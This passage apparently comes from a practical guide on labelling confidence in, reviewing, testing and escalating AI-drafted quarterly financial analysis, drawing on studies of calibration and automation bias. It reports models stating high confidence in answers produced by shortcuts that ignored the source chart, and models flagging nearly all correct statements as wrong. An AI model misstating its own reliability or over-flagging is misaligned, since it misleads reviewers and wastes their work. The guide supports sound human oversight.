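The easiest way to label certainty is to ask the model to write a percentage beside each statement. This works with any model, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the model gives its answer and its confidence in a single run. However, the percentage is also generated text, so a model can write "95%" without checking anything.

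A program can also estimate confidence from token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each one. Averaging these over an answer takes almost no computation, but many vendors don't supply them. They also measure how predictable the wording is, so a common phrase in financial writing, such as "driven by freight costs", can score highly even when it is false. In one variant, the program asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of the word "true", which requires a second run.

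A third method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. Each repeat adds to the cost, and the answers will also agree if the model makes the same mistake every time. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, put about 6,100 questions on company filings to three small open models, then repeated questions eight times. Of the answers that all eight repeats confirmed, 15–23% were wrong, depending on the model. In the most common type of confident error, the model had the right inputs but calculated the wrong result. Larger models probably make fewer such errors.

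Finally, a label can record which checks a statement has passed, such as recalculation or a source check. The checks take time, but a finance team that follows the earlier steps has already done most of them. This label doesn't show how likely a statement is to be true, and a wrong statement can pass a weak check. For example, the $221.5m revenue figure behind the draft's growth rate would pass a check that only confirms it appears in the earnings release.

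*Uncertainty Quantification for Financial Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of confidence methods, supports putting evidence first when a model extracts or summarises financial information. The output is reliable only if it uses the right document, version, period and unit. A model's stated confidence or repeated answers may flag doubtful cases, but they can't show that the evidence is valid.

A single score also mixes two problems, according to *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026). The model may answer a question wrongly, or it may answer one it should have declined to answer. For example, it may split the manufacturer's materials cost by product line when the ledger has only the total. In five small models, confidence in the output was a poor guide to whether a question had an answer, scoring 0.54–0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

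### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the statements it marks "80%" are correct. A model is overconfident if fewer are correct and underconfident if more are.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. The team checks a set of statements, sorts them into groups by stated confidence, and finds the gap in each group between the share correct and the average confidence. It then adds up the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

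Expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (group size / total) × |share correct − stated confidence|

In the following illustration, a model has labelled 400 statements and reviewers have then checked every one:

| Label | Statements | Stated confidence | Share correct | Errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 350 | 99% | 98% | 7 | 1 point |
| Low | 50 | 70% | 80% | 10 | 10 points |
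| Total | 400 | | 95.75% | 17 | |

The calibration error is 350/400 × 1 plus 50/400 × 10, or about 2 percentage points, which is very good. But if the team had sent only the low group to review, it would have missed 7 of the 17 errors, or 41%. Most statements are in the high group, so even a low error rate there produces many of the errors.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its errors aren't in the low-confidence group. If it gave all 400 statements a confidence of 95.75%, its calibration error would be zero, but the labels wouldn't help the reviewer find the 17 errors. A team should also measure what share of the errors is in the group it plans to review.

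The calibration error also depends on how the statements are grouped. If the team put all 400 statements into one group, the average stated confidence would be 95.4% and the calibration error only 0.4 points, because overconfidence in the high group and underconfidence in the low group would mostly cancel out. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, prefer the Brier score because it needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

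Both measures count every error equally. A wrong revenue growth rate counts as much as a wrong date in a footnote, so the seven errors the reviewers missed could matter more than the ten they found.

### Stated confidence in financial tasks

Most studies of financial tasks find that models are overconfident, often by a wide margin. In *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding*, Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on questions about financial charts and documents. Three methods that estimated confidence from the models' own outputs had calibration errors of 25–58 percentage points. When asked to judge their own answers, the models gave more than 80% confidence to 87–94% of the wrong ones.

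Small programs trained to read the models' internal calculations gave the best-calibrated results. One had errors of 9–15 points. A company can use this method only with a model it runs itself, because vendors don't give customers access to those calculations.

*Automated Analysis of Sustainability Reports* (2025) found even larger errors when models had to identify companies' economic activities from their reports, using the EU's classification of sustainable activities. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 was strongly overconfident and had the worst calibration error, at 68 points. The paper attributes the errors partly to missing information, since the correct answers depended on internal assessments and the models had only public data. A finance team can give its model more of the relevant records, so the model's error may be smaller.

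A model's confidence can be informative and still be a poor basis for choosing which answers to review. In *Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering* (2025), the stronger of two models was confident about 88.9% of its answers. It got 75.0% of those right, compared with 54.5% of the rest. But because it was confident so often, about four-fifths of its errors were among its confident answers. The weaker model was confident less often, and about 63% of its errors were among its confident answers.

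Good writing doesn't indicate accuracy either. *ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on financial research questions with definite answers and on writing long reports. GPT-5.5 answered 27.5% of the questions correctly in both English and Chinese, but its reports scored 63 and 57 out of 100. The report scores came mostly from a language model applying experts' criteria, and the questions and reports covered different tasks. Still, a CFO who judged the system by its reports would probably trust its figures too much.

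Models can also give too many warnings. In Panda's test, when the models worked from a checklist, nine of fourteen complete runs flagged 95–100% of the unaltered financial statements as wrong. With that many warnings, a reviewer still has to check nearly every statement.

### Stated confidence in other tasks

Newer and larger models do better on some general tests, but the results vary widely. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. All the models it tested were overconfident. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, at 12 points, and GPT-5.2 with its longest reasoning setting had the highest, at 39.5 points.

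ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions that they had written themselves and kept private. Each question had four options, so a model that guessed and stated 25% every time would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guessing score. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models in the test. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so the direction of the bias isn't always the same.

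The two studies also found different effects of reasoning on calibration. In the prediction-market test, the model with the longest reasoning was the worst calibrated. In the multiple-choice test, GPT-5 was better calibrated at its standard and high reasoning settings than at its low one. A company therefore can't assume that a newer model or a longer reasoning setting will produce better labels.

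### Guesses and shortcuts

It would help a reviewer if a model marked its own guesses. Models do this fairly well when a question is obviously impossible to answer. For example, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked models for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. On such questions, models usually stated 25% confidence, the chance of guessing one of four options correctly. They guessed right more often than that, so they were slightly underconfident.

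Models' stated confidence is much less reliable when they take a shortcut on a question that looks normal. Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced each financial chart with a random image and looked for answers whose first token stayed the same. The models had apparently produced these answers without using the chart. Their average stated confidence in them was still 90–93%, although only 27–61% were right, depending on the question set. In the set with 61%, the question text often contained enough information to answer, so ignoring the chart wasn't necessarily a shortcut.

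Neither study asked a model directly whether it had guessed or skipped a source, so they are only indirect evidence of how it would answer. The questions in a quarterly analysis look answerable, so it is probably closer to the chart test. For example, when a model splits the materials cost using a percentage from an old presentation, the question gives no sign that the answer is a guess. The team should still ask the model to list its guesses, because this takes little time and may reveal some, but an empty list is weak evidence that there are none.

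### The case for and against confidence thresholds

COSO recommends setting confidence thresholds and having people review whatever falls below them. For example, when an AI system extracts data from documents, a person should check the fields with low scores. In another example, a system that reconciles accounts posts a match by itself only if its confidence is above a validated threshold and the match breaks no company policy. The practical argument for thresholds is strong, because a company may process thousands of items a month and can't have people check each one.

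The FRC allows something similar in its example of contract review. An audit firm uses a language model to identify contracts with a higher risk of revenue errors, and the auditors then test those contracts. The firm instructs the model to refer cases for human judgement when it isn't confident about how to apply a criterion. By default, nobody reviews the model's classification of each contract.

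The objection is that this kind of review misses errors made with high confidence. Wang measured this by ranking answers from one small model, Qwen3-8B, by the probability the model gave to each being true. Reviewing the lowest-ranked 20% of answers found 37% of all errors, but only 23% of the confident errors, where the model had given the same wrong answer every time. Picking answers at random would have found about 20%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same method found only 7% of the confident errors.

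Instructions to escalate can also fail because of their wording. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested prompts that told models to decline a question when their confidence was below a set level. A prompt used for GPT-4o hardly worked on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings, and 13 made Gemma decline more than 80% of questions when the required confidence was 100%. In the FRC's example, the firm includes deliberately ambiguous contracts in its tests to see whether the model escalates them. Such tests are useful, but they don't cover cases that the model answers wrongly with high confidence.

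The best reply to the objection is to set the threshold from tests on the company's own data. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that a finance team could adapt:

1. Collect statements from past drafts, with the model's confidence scores, and check them all.
2. For each possible threshold, count the errors among the statements above it.
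3. Calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given the number of statements checked.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which that upper limit is still acceptable.

The third step matters because small tests provide little evidence. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the statements above a threshold are wrong, the team must check about 300 of them and find no errors. The high group in the illustration would fail this test because 2% of its statements were wrong.

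The team should set a separate threshold for each model and each type of statement. With a 20% limit on errors, one of the methods that Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested could accept 94.4% of one model's answers about charts without review, but it could accept only 1.0% with a single threshold for all five models. At a stricter 5% limit, a shared threshold let less than 1% of answers skip review with any of the three methods for which they report this figure.

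A threshold can also stop working when the task changes. Wang trained programs to detect errors from the models' internal calculations, and these programs found more errors than checks based on the models' own confidence. But a program trained on one set of questions about filings did clearly worse on another set. The finance team should therefore repeat its tests after changing the model, the instructions or the type of analysis. COSO's reconciliation example has a similar safeguard, in which several people approve any change to the threshold and a sample of results is checked afterwards.

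The team should also check a random sample of the high-confidence statements every quarter. In the illustration, a sample of 50 of the 350 statements would contain one of the seven errors on average and would have about a one-in-three chance of containing none. Sampling at this rate mainly shows whether the threshold still works, because most of the errors would remain in the draft. If the sample contains an error, the reviewer should check every similar statement. The reviewer should also check the most important statements, such as revenue growth and the cause of the lower margin, whatever their score.

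A score threshold for review makes more sense for thousands of small transactions than for a quarterly analysis. Code can recalculate every figure quickly, so there is no reason to skip those with high scores. The reviewer can use scores to decide which causes and judgements to read first, but shouldn't use them to skip any.

### A label scheme based on evidence

The finance team can base its main label on the checks that each statement has passed. Four labels are enough:

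| Label | When it applies | Example | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculated | A separate calculation from the locked data gives the same figure | Revenue growth of 9.1% | A clerk may have posted an entry to the wrong account |
| Sourced | A reviewer has opened the cited record and confirmed that it is current, supports the statement and doesn't conflict with other records | The company corrected last year's third-quarter revenue to $220.0m | The record itself may be mistaken |
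| Estimated | The amount depends on an assumption that has an owner and an entry in the assumption register | Allowance of $3.2m | The assumption may be unreasonable |
| Unverified | Nobody has completed the necessary check | Suppliers' price rises caused the higher materials cost | Anything |

Every statement starts as "unverified". A program can assign "recalculated" when the figures match, and a reviewer assigns the other labels. The model that wrote the draft shouldn't assign any, because its labels would be just another way of stating its confidence. If someone edits the statement or the accountants post a late entry that affects it, the label returns to "unverified". A statement that fails a check should be corrected or deleted rather than labelled.

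As with citations, each statement gets its own label, even if it shares a sentence with others. A figure that uses an estimate keeps the label "estimated" even if the arithmetic is right.

The labels don't show how likely a statement is to be right, but the team can estimate this by checking a sample of statements with each label and recording how many are wrong. If many "sourced" statements are wrong, reviewers are probably approving citations without reading them closely.

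The scheme also can't label what the draft leaves out, so the reviewer still needs the separate list of expected items.

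## Human review and the errors reviewers miss

A label such as "sourced" is only as reliable as the reviewer who assigned it. A finance team has to decide how much of the draft people should check, who should check it, and how to find the errors those reviewers miss.

### How much to check

COSO describes human review as a range, from repeating all of the model's work to looking only at a risk-based sample of exceptions, such as items that an automatic check has flagged. The right amount depends on how much damage an error could do, how fast it could spread and how hard it is to detect. A program can easily detect a wrong growth rate, but it can't detect by recalculating that "adequate" is the wrong word for the $3.2m allowance, so that word needs more of a reviewer's time than all the percentages.

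The FRC treats review as one of four safeguards, alongside the tool's design, its testing and staff training, and more of one can justify less of another. If a tool does consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, review can be lighter. If staff write their own instructions for the model, a central team's tests are a less reliable guide to the results, and review may need to be heavier.

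The FRC's two examples use human review differently. For the summary of board minutes, the auditor reads the minutes as well and must look more closely wherever the summary conflicts with what the auditor already knew. The firm considered whether a more complex system could make this reading unnecessary, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough. The contract tool only chooses which contracts the auditors will test. Nobody checks its classifications one by one, but the auditors watch for signs of poor sorting as they test.

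A quarterly analysis is closer to the board minutes, because the CFO reads the model's text itself and draws conclusions from it.

The weakness in the FRC's trade-off is that a company could accept a mediocre tool because it plans a thorough review, and then find that its reviewers miss most of the errors. The FRC recognises this, and lists errors that reviewers can't reliably detect among the reasons for stricter rules on how staff use a tool. The finance team should therefore test how well its reviewers catch errors, as well as testing its model.

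The safest approach with a new tool is to do the work twice. The FRC notes that audit teams often carry out the usual procedure in full while a tool is on limited release. For the first two quarters, an accountant at the manufacturer could write the analysis without seeing the draft, and the team could then compare the two. This is expensive, but it gives the team its own error counts, which it needs to justify a lighter review. If the model or instructions change, the team should return to the heavier review until it has new results.

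The amount of review also affects whether the company is relying on AI for a financial reporting control. In COSO's example, a system matches journal entries to their supporting documents. The company is relying on AI if a manager approves the matches using only the system's output, but not if the person responsible repeats the matching for all or a sample of the entries and documents the result.

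For the manufacturer, a reasonable division of the work would be:

| Type of statement | Who reviews it | How much | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure or ratio | An accountant who didn't set up the model | Code recalculates all of them. The accountant settles every difference and repeats a sample by hand. | Knowledge of the ledger and the ratio definitions |
| Fact from a document | An accountant, or a lawyer for contract terms | All of them at first. If few prove wrong, all that support a conclusion and a random sample of the rest. | Recognising outdated versions and exceptions |
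| Cause | The manager responsible for the cost, then a senior accountant | All | Knowledge of the operations, and the ability to split a change into its parts |
| Estimate | A senior accountant who doesn't own the assumption | All significant estimates, including method, data and assumptions | Knowledge of the accounting rules for that estimate |
| Judgement | The controller, who runs the accounting department | All | Enough seniority to disagree with the estimate's owner |
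| Missing item | Someone who knows the business and hasn't read the draft | The whole quarter | Knowledge of contracts, disputes and unusual transactions |

Sampling works better for checking figures than for checking explanations of what caused them. If the same code calculates 200 ratios, a fault in the code will probably affect many of them, and even a small sample may reveal it. Each explanation is a claim about a different event, so a correct explanation of freight costs is no evidence that the explanation of materials costs is correct.

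### Choosing the reviewers

COSO wants qualified people to review every material forecast or draft analysis, and it considers their competence and independence critical. It gives an example of how a company can get this wrong without noticing. An internal audit department used AI to send audit files to reviewers with the right expertise, but someone had labelled the expertise incorrectly, so the files from a control test went to a junior employee. The department then added a second check for high-risk files and those related to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

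General accounting knowledge may not be enough. The FRC wants reviewers to compare the output with their own understanding of the company. Someone who knows that freight is always about 4% of the manufacturer's revenue will immediately doubt the draft's explanation of the margin, while an equally good accountant from another company might not.

As with the recalculation, the person who configures the model should not approve its output. COSO warns that someone could change the settings to commit fraud, but an honest mistake is probably more common. Suppose an analyst tells the model to leave out one-off items below $2.5m, and the draft omits the $2.0m legal settlement. The same analyst would see nothing wrong, because the model followed the instructions, but another reviewer would ask where the settlement was.

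Access rights are the simplest way to enforce the separation. The analyst can edit the model's instructions but can't mark a statement as reviewed. The reviewer can read the instructions to help explain odd results but can't change them. A second person approves each change before the next draft.

When reviewers disagree, COSO recommends recording the contrary information. For an estimate, that information belongs in the assumption register, under the alternatives considered.

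### How many planted errors people find

There is little good evidence on how many errors accountants find in AI-written analysis, but one recent measurement comes from scientific research. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an AI system that carries out research projects, in this case predicting the effects of protein mutations. The researchers generated a paper about one of the system's projects, inserted errors that misrepresented the results, and gave eight reviewers an hour to find the errors. Four reviewers had the paper and the computer code. The other four also had the system's saved records and an AI assistant that could search them and answer questions.

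The reviewers with only the paper and the code reported 21 problems in total, one of which matched an inserted error. Those with an assistant and more records reported 33, of which 14 matched. The groups were tiny, and either the assistant or the extra records could explain the better result. These figures can't serve as a detection rate for accountants, partly because a quarterly analysis is easier to check than a machine-learning project.

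The experiment shows that reviewers can make many comments and still review poorly. The first group made more than five comments per person, and some may have identified genuine faults. But judging the review by the number of comments would have greatly overstated its quality.

Another test in *DiscoveryAgent* suggests that reviewers need evidence they can find quickly. AI auditors looked for 25 falsified claims among 50. Their score, out of 1, combined the share of false claims they found with the share of flagged claims that were actually false. The best auditor scored 0.965 with the system's well-organised records, but only 0.268 with the report alone. In the less organised records of another system, all three auditors missed that the report had dropped a warning about its method, because the evidence was spread over several experiments. A human reviewer with an hour would probably struggle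 with such records too.

This is a reason for finance teams to put the cited passage next to each statement. A reviewer who has to search three folders for a loan agreement is more likely to give up and trust the draft.

### Automation bias

Reviewers also miss errors because they trust the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. According to earlier research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. A reviewer of the manufacturer's draft makes the first error by accepting freight as the cause of the lower margin, and the second by not noticing that the legal settlement is missing.

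The safety report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they had more favourable attitudes to AI. The task wasn't accounting, but the effect of effort probably applies to financial review too, since approving a sentence takes one click and rejecting it can take an afternoon of calls to the purchasing department. According to the report, the strength of this bias towards accepting AI suggestions varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

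The best-known evidence on accountants comes from a 2025 study by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms. The firms' software suggests a category for each transaction, with a confidence score.

How accountants used these confidence scores depended on their experience. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence fell. Junior accountants were more likely to accept a suggestion even when the software had marked it as uncertain, and they gained less from the software. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants in general still tended to follow the suggestions for uncertain transactions. A low score therefore doesn't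 guarantee a careful check, which weakens the case for review systems that depend on flags.

More experienced accountants also used the software for different tasks. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), which quotes the study, reports that one standard deviation more experience was associated with 6% more use of AI for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals. Accruals require more judgement, so experienced accountants seem to have kept more of the difficult work for themselves.

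The study has clear limits as evidence on reviewing a quarterly analysis. Categorising transactions is simpler than checking an explanation of a margin, and the firms had chosen to use AI, so they may already have differed from other firms. Choi and Xie acknowledge this second problem in their trial registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), and plan an experiment that randomly assigns 50 accountants to use AI and 50 to work without it. In a pilot, the accountants with AI were faster and more accurate. That result is compatible with automation bias, because people who follow software that is usually right will make fewer mistakes overall but will also repeat the software's mistakes.

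Reviewers can also distrust a model too much, and an explanation seems to affect whether they trust it. In *On humans and AI*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2026) gave people a financial reporting dilemma and advice from language models. People followed the advice when it came with an explanation and tended to discount it otherwise. The dilemmas were matters of judgement, so following the advice wasn't necessarily an error.

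### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer seems an obvious solution, but the benefit depends on how independently that person works. Suppose a long draft contains 100 errors and a reviewer finds 60% of them. The rates in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how the arithmetic works:

| Review | Calculation | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 100 × 0.4 | 40 |
| A second reviewer works independently and also finds 60% | 40 × 0.4 | 16 |
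| A second reviewer trusts the first and finds 20% of the rest | 40 × 0.8 | 32 |

The second reviewer removes 24 errors when working independently but only 8 when trusting the first reviewer, although the company pays for two reviews in both cases.

Even 16 is optimistic, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose each reviewer finds 90% of the 50 easiest errors and 30% of the 50 hardest, which is still 60% on average. Two independent reviewers would then leave about 25 errors, nearly all of them hard ones. A third reviewer with the same skills would leave about 17. Someone with different skills, such as the purchasing manager, would probably find more of the hard errors.

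To keep the reviews independent, the second reviewer shouldn't see the first reviewer's notes or approval marks until both have finished. One reviewer can also start from the draft and look for the evidence behind it, while the other starts from the ledger and source documents and checks how they are represented in the draft.

Comparing two reviewers' lists of errors gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. If the first reviewer finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with 8 on both lists, the second has found two-thirds of the errors the first found. If the second reviewer also found two-thirds of all the errors in the draft, the total is 15. The two reviewers found 14 different errors between them, so about one remains. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to miss the same hard errors.

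### Which remedies have evidence

**Forming an expectation first** has the best support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. The FRC recommends something similar for some reviews. For instance, an auditor may have to think about what the risks are before reviewing an AI-generated list of them. The research wasn't about quarterly analysis, but the method takes little enough effort to use anyway.

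At the manufacturer, the reviewer would write down an expected range for each important figure before opening the draft. If nothing unusual had happened to prices or costs, gross margin should be close to last year's 36.0%, perhaps between 35.5% and 36.5%. Half a percentage point is worth $1.2m of gross profit, slightly more than 5% of the quarter's pre-tax income. The actual 35.0% falls outside the range, so the reviewer would start looking for a cause before reading about freight. For the allowance, a reviewer who had seen the schedule of overdue accounts would expect about $4.35m and question a figure of $3.2m.

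The reviewer's expectation for a figure must not come from the draft or from the model that wrote it. The reviewer should also save that expectation with a date and time, because it's easy to adjust a guess after seeing the draft's figure.

There is also some evidence for making checks easier. In the experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to make corrections when doing so took more effort. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. This complicates one of the FRC's suggestions, that the tool show its reasoning and the information it considered so that auditors don't misinterpret the result. A reviewer can open the references and check them, but the reasoning may simply make a wrong answer more convincing. A cautious team would therefore show the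 source passage first and the model's reasoning only on request.

**Planting known errors** works well as a measurement. COSO recommends simulated attacks, independent challenge sessions and reviews of how well people operate the controls, and planted errors can form part of these. The team could proceed as follows:

1. Someone outside the review makes a copy of the draft and inserts errors of several kinds, such as a wrong growth rate, an outdated contract term and a missing charge.
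2. That person keeps a list of every change.
3. The reviewers check the copy in the usual way, without knowing where the errors are.
4. A program compares their findings with the list and confirms that none of the planted errors is in the real draft.

The last step is essential because a planted error that reached the 10-Q would be worse than most errors the test could find. Using a draft from a past quarter avoids that risk, but reviewers will know it is a test and may take more care than usual.

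A single test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer finds 6 of 10 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Finding 24 of 40 over four quarters narrows the range to roughly 43–75%. The team can use the rate to estimate how many real errors remain. A reviewer who finds 60% of the planted errors and 9 real ones has probably missed about 6 more, if the real errors are as hard to find as the planted ones. Real errors are often harder to find, because people tend to plant errors they would notice themselves.

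*DiscoveryAgent* used planted errors to measure detection, but the experiment doesn't show whether regular tests of this kind make reviewers more careful. The FRC's recommended training covers automation bias, and the safety report lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy, but neither reports a measured effect on accountants.

The argument for **rotating reviewers** is mostly common sense. Someone who has approved the same analysis for eight quarters may stop reading the familiar parts. But rotation also removes the person who knows, for example, that freight is always 4% of revenue, and the FRC wants reviewers to have that kind of knowledge. A compromise is to replace one of two reviewers each year, so the other can still recognise what is normal.

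**Limiting the volume** each person reviews is also plausible, but the evidence is indirect. COSO warns that people who receive too many alerts may miss real incidents. Holmstrom and Peters's *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?* predicts that automation reduces auditors' motivation and worsens their judgement, but it is a proposal for two experiments and has no results yet. Neither source establishes how many statements a person can check in a day. A finance team could find out by planting errors early and late in a long draft and comparing how many reviewers catch. Until then, it is sensible for reviewers to read the causes and judgements first, while they are still fresh.

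### The cost of checking

Finance teams spent 26% of the working week checking AI output, according to a July 2026 Datarails survey of 270 CFOs and other finance leaders, reported in ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop*. In a team of five, that is more than one full-time employee's work. Of the finance leaders surveyed, 96% spent at least a tenth of their own time on this checking, and 8% spent more than half.

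Datarails sells finance software, so it benefits if CFOs think general-purpose AI tools need a lot of checking. CFO Upside's *CFOs Add AI Fact-Checking to Duty List* reports that the research firm Global Surveyz conducted the survey at companies with at least 1,000 employees and $100m in revenue. The percentages are the respondents' own estimates, which are rarely precise. They also cover all uses of AI in finance, so the share for quarterly analysis could be higher or lower.

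Jonathan Marciano, a Datarails vice president, told CFO Upside that for most finance teams AI has "added a second job on top: checking the AI". The argument is that someone who must read every source and recalculate every figure might as well write the analysis.

"The time savings do not eliminate review; they change where the effort goes," says Erik Nakamura, CFO of the newspaper and software company Daily Journal, in CFO Upside's *Accounting's AI Boom Is Widening the Experience Gap*. His department uses AI to organise information and reach a first draft sooner. Its accountants then check whether the analysis agrees with the data and whether the accounting treatment is right. Choi and Xie's results also suggest that AI can save time even with checking included. Accountants who used it closed the monthly books 7.5 days earlier, though their firms had chosen to use AI and the work was mostly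 bookkeeping.

The survey can't settle the argument because it gives a figure for checking time without comparing it to the time people take to write and review an analysis themselves. Suppose an accountant takes 40 hours to write the analysis and a colleague takes 10 hours to review it. If drafting with a model takes 4 hours, the company saves time as long as checking takes less than 46 hours. The manufacturer could record these hours for two quarters to see whether it saves time.

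The survey also suggests that some of the checking comes from poor data. Among finance leaders whose data was in disconnected systems, 76% spent more than a quarter of their time on checking. Connecting the ledger, contracts and memos before drafting would probably save more time than using a better model. 56% of respondents said colleagues had received materially different outputs from the same prompt and data. A review therefore applies only to the version the reviewer read. If someone reruns the model to improve the wording, the checks have to start again, so it is better to edit the reviewed text by hand.

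Only 5% of finance leaders would give the board an AI-produced financial report that nobody had reviewed. A more realistic danger is that a tired reviewer completes the required review in ten minutes.

### How junior accountants learn to review

Accountants have traditionally learned to recognise errors by doing the routine work that companies now give to AI. Firms may also need fewer beginners. CFO Upside cites a 2025 Business Insider report on an internal PwC presentation, which projected that the firm would hire about a third fewer junior associates in the United States by 2028, partly because of AI. The FRC mentions the gradual loss of human expertise as a risk of using AI but doesn't cover it in its guidance.

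AI can help beginners do better work. CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* describes a study in which novice auditors with generative AI identified more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors without it. Experienced auditors with AI did best, so experience still helped. But the task was to list risks, and someone who can do that well with AI can't necessarily tell when the AI has made a mistake.

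Using AI may hide a lack of understanding. *Trusting the Tool* mentions recent research on office work in which fluent help from a language model left people feeling they understood a lot when they had learned the least. Auditors seem cautious for similar reasons. Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust* reports that 88% of those surveyed by Caseware, which sells audit software, saw at least some risk that AI would undermine professional judgement. Respondents generally trusted first-year staff to use AI only for routine tasks.

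Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, recommends simulations, such as mock audits, in which beginners can make mistakes without consequences. He compares them to flight simulators. He also wants employers to give people cases to solve without AI, first in the job interview and then regularly at work, because a correct answer produced with AI doesn't show what the person knows.

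The manufacturer could build such an exercise from its own past quarters. A junior accountant first writes a short analysis from the trial balances, without the model. The junior then receives an AI draft for the same quarter with planted errors, marks everything that looks wrong and cites a record for each objection. A senior accountant checks the results, including any correct statements the junior rejected, because a reviewer who objected to everything would also catch every error.

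The exercises should include errors that recalculation can't reveal. Most trainees will find the error in the 8.4% growth rate when they recalculate it, but fewer will ask whether freight could have lowered the margin or notice that the settlement is missing. Until a trainee finds such errors reliably, it is sensible for the trainee to check figures and citations and for a senior accountant to review the causes, estimates and judgements with the trainee present.

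## Escalating a problem and signing off the analysis

Reviewers can correct a wrong growth rate themselves, but they do not have the authority to choose between an allowance of $3.2m and one of $4.35m. Escalation means passing a matter like this to someone with more authority or expertise because it meets a condition the company has set. At sign-off, named people approve the analysis and take responsibility for their part of it.

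### What goes up, to whom and how fast

An error doesn't need to go to the controller if the reviewer knows its cause and can correct it. The 8.4% growth rate came from an outdated earnings release, so correcting it took a few minutes. A difference that nobody can explain is more serious, because its cause may have affected other figures.

COSO recommends that every AI tool have a named owner with the authority to change it, and that the assigned responsibilities include escalation paths. The manufacturer could start with these rules:

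| Condition | Who receives it | Deadline | What stops meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A difference the reviewer can't explain | Controller, and the CFO if it could reach $1.1m | One working day | Approval of the figure and of everything calculated from it |
| A missing source, or sources that conflict | Controller, who asks the legal department about contracts | Two working days | Use of the statement, which stays "unverified" |
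| A changed or disputed estimate | Controller, then the CFO and the disclosure committee if the change reaches $1.1m or alters the earnings trend | One working day | Approval of the estimate and all profit figures |
| A sign of fraud | Head of the legal department and chair of the audit committee, who informs the external auditor | The same day | Sign-off of the whole analysis |
| A disagreement between reviewers | Controller, or the CFO if the controller is one of them | Two working days | Approval of the statement |
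| A change of model or prompt during the quarter | Controller and the tool's owner | Before anyone uses the new version | Use of the new version's text, and any lighter review |

The $1.1m limit is 5% of the quarter's pre-tax income. It determines who looks at a problem, not whether the problem is material. The disclosure committee is a group of managers, usually from finance, legal and investor relations, who decide what the company needs to disclose in its filings. The SEC has recommended such committees since 2002 but doesn't require them. In a company without one, the CFO and the head of the legal department can do this work.

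If a recipient doesn't answer by the deadline, the matter should go to the next level automatically. Otherwise, a busy controller could stop an escalation by not opening an email.

Signs of fraud need a separate reporting route because the controller or CFO may be involved. Suppose a reviewer notices that someone extended the due dates of several large invoices in the last week of September, so the customers no longer appeared overdue. There may be an innocent explanation, but the reviewer should save the records and report the changes without questioning the person who made them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires audit committees to provide a confidential channel for employees' concerns about accounting.

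COSO counts prompts, thresholds and connections to data sources as critical settings that need the same care as any other controlled system setting. A vendor may update its model during the quarter, and the change can be easy to overlook, so a program should save the model's version and the prompt with every draft and report any change.

### Why the model shouldn't choose what to escalate

A model that decides when to escalate a problem has to detect its own mistakes. In the *FinBalance* test, models missed about one in five contradictions between documents. A model also has no information about some of the conditions in the table, such as a disagreement between two reviewers. Code can compare every difference with the $1.1m limit and give the same answer each time.

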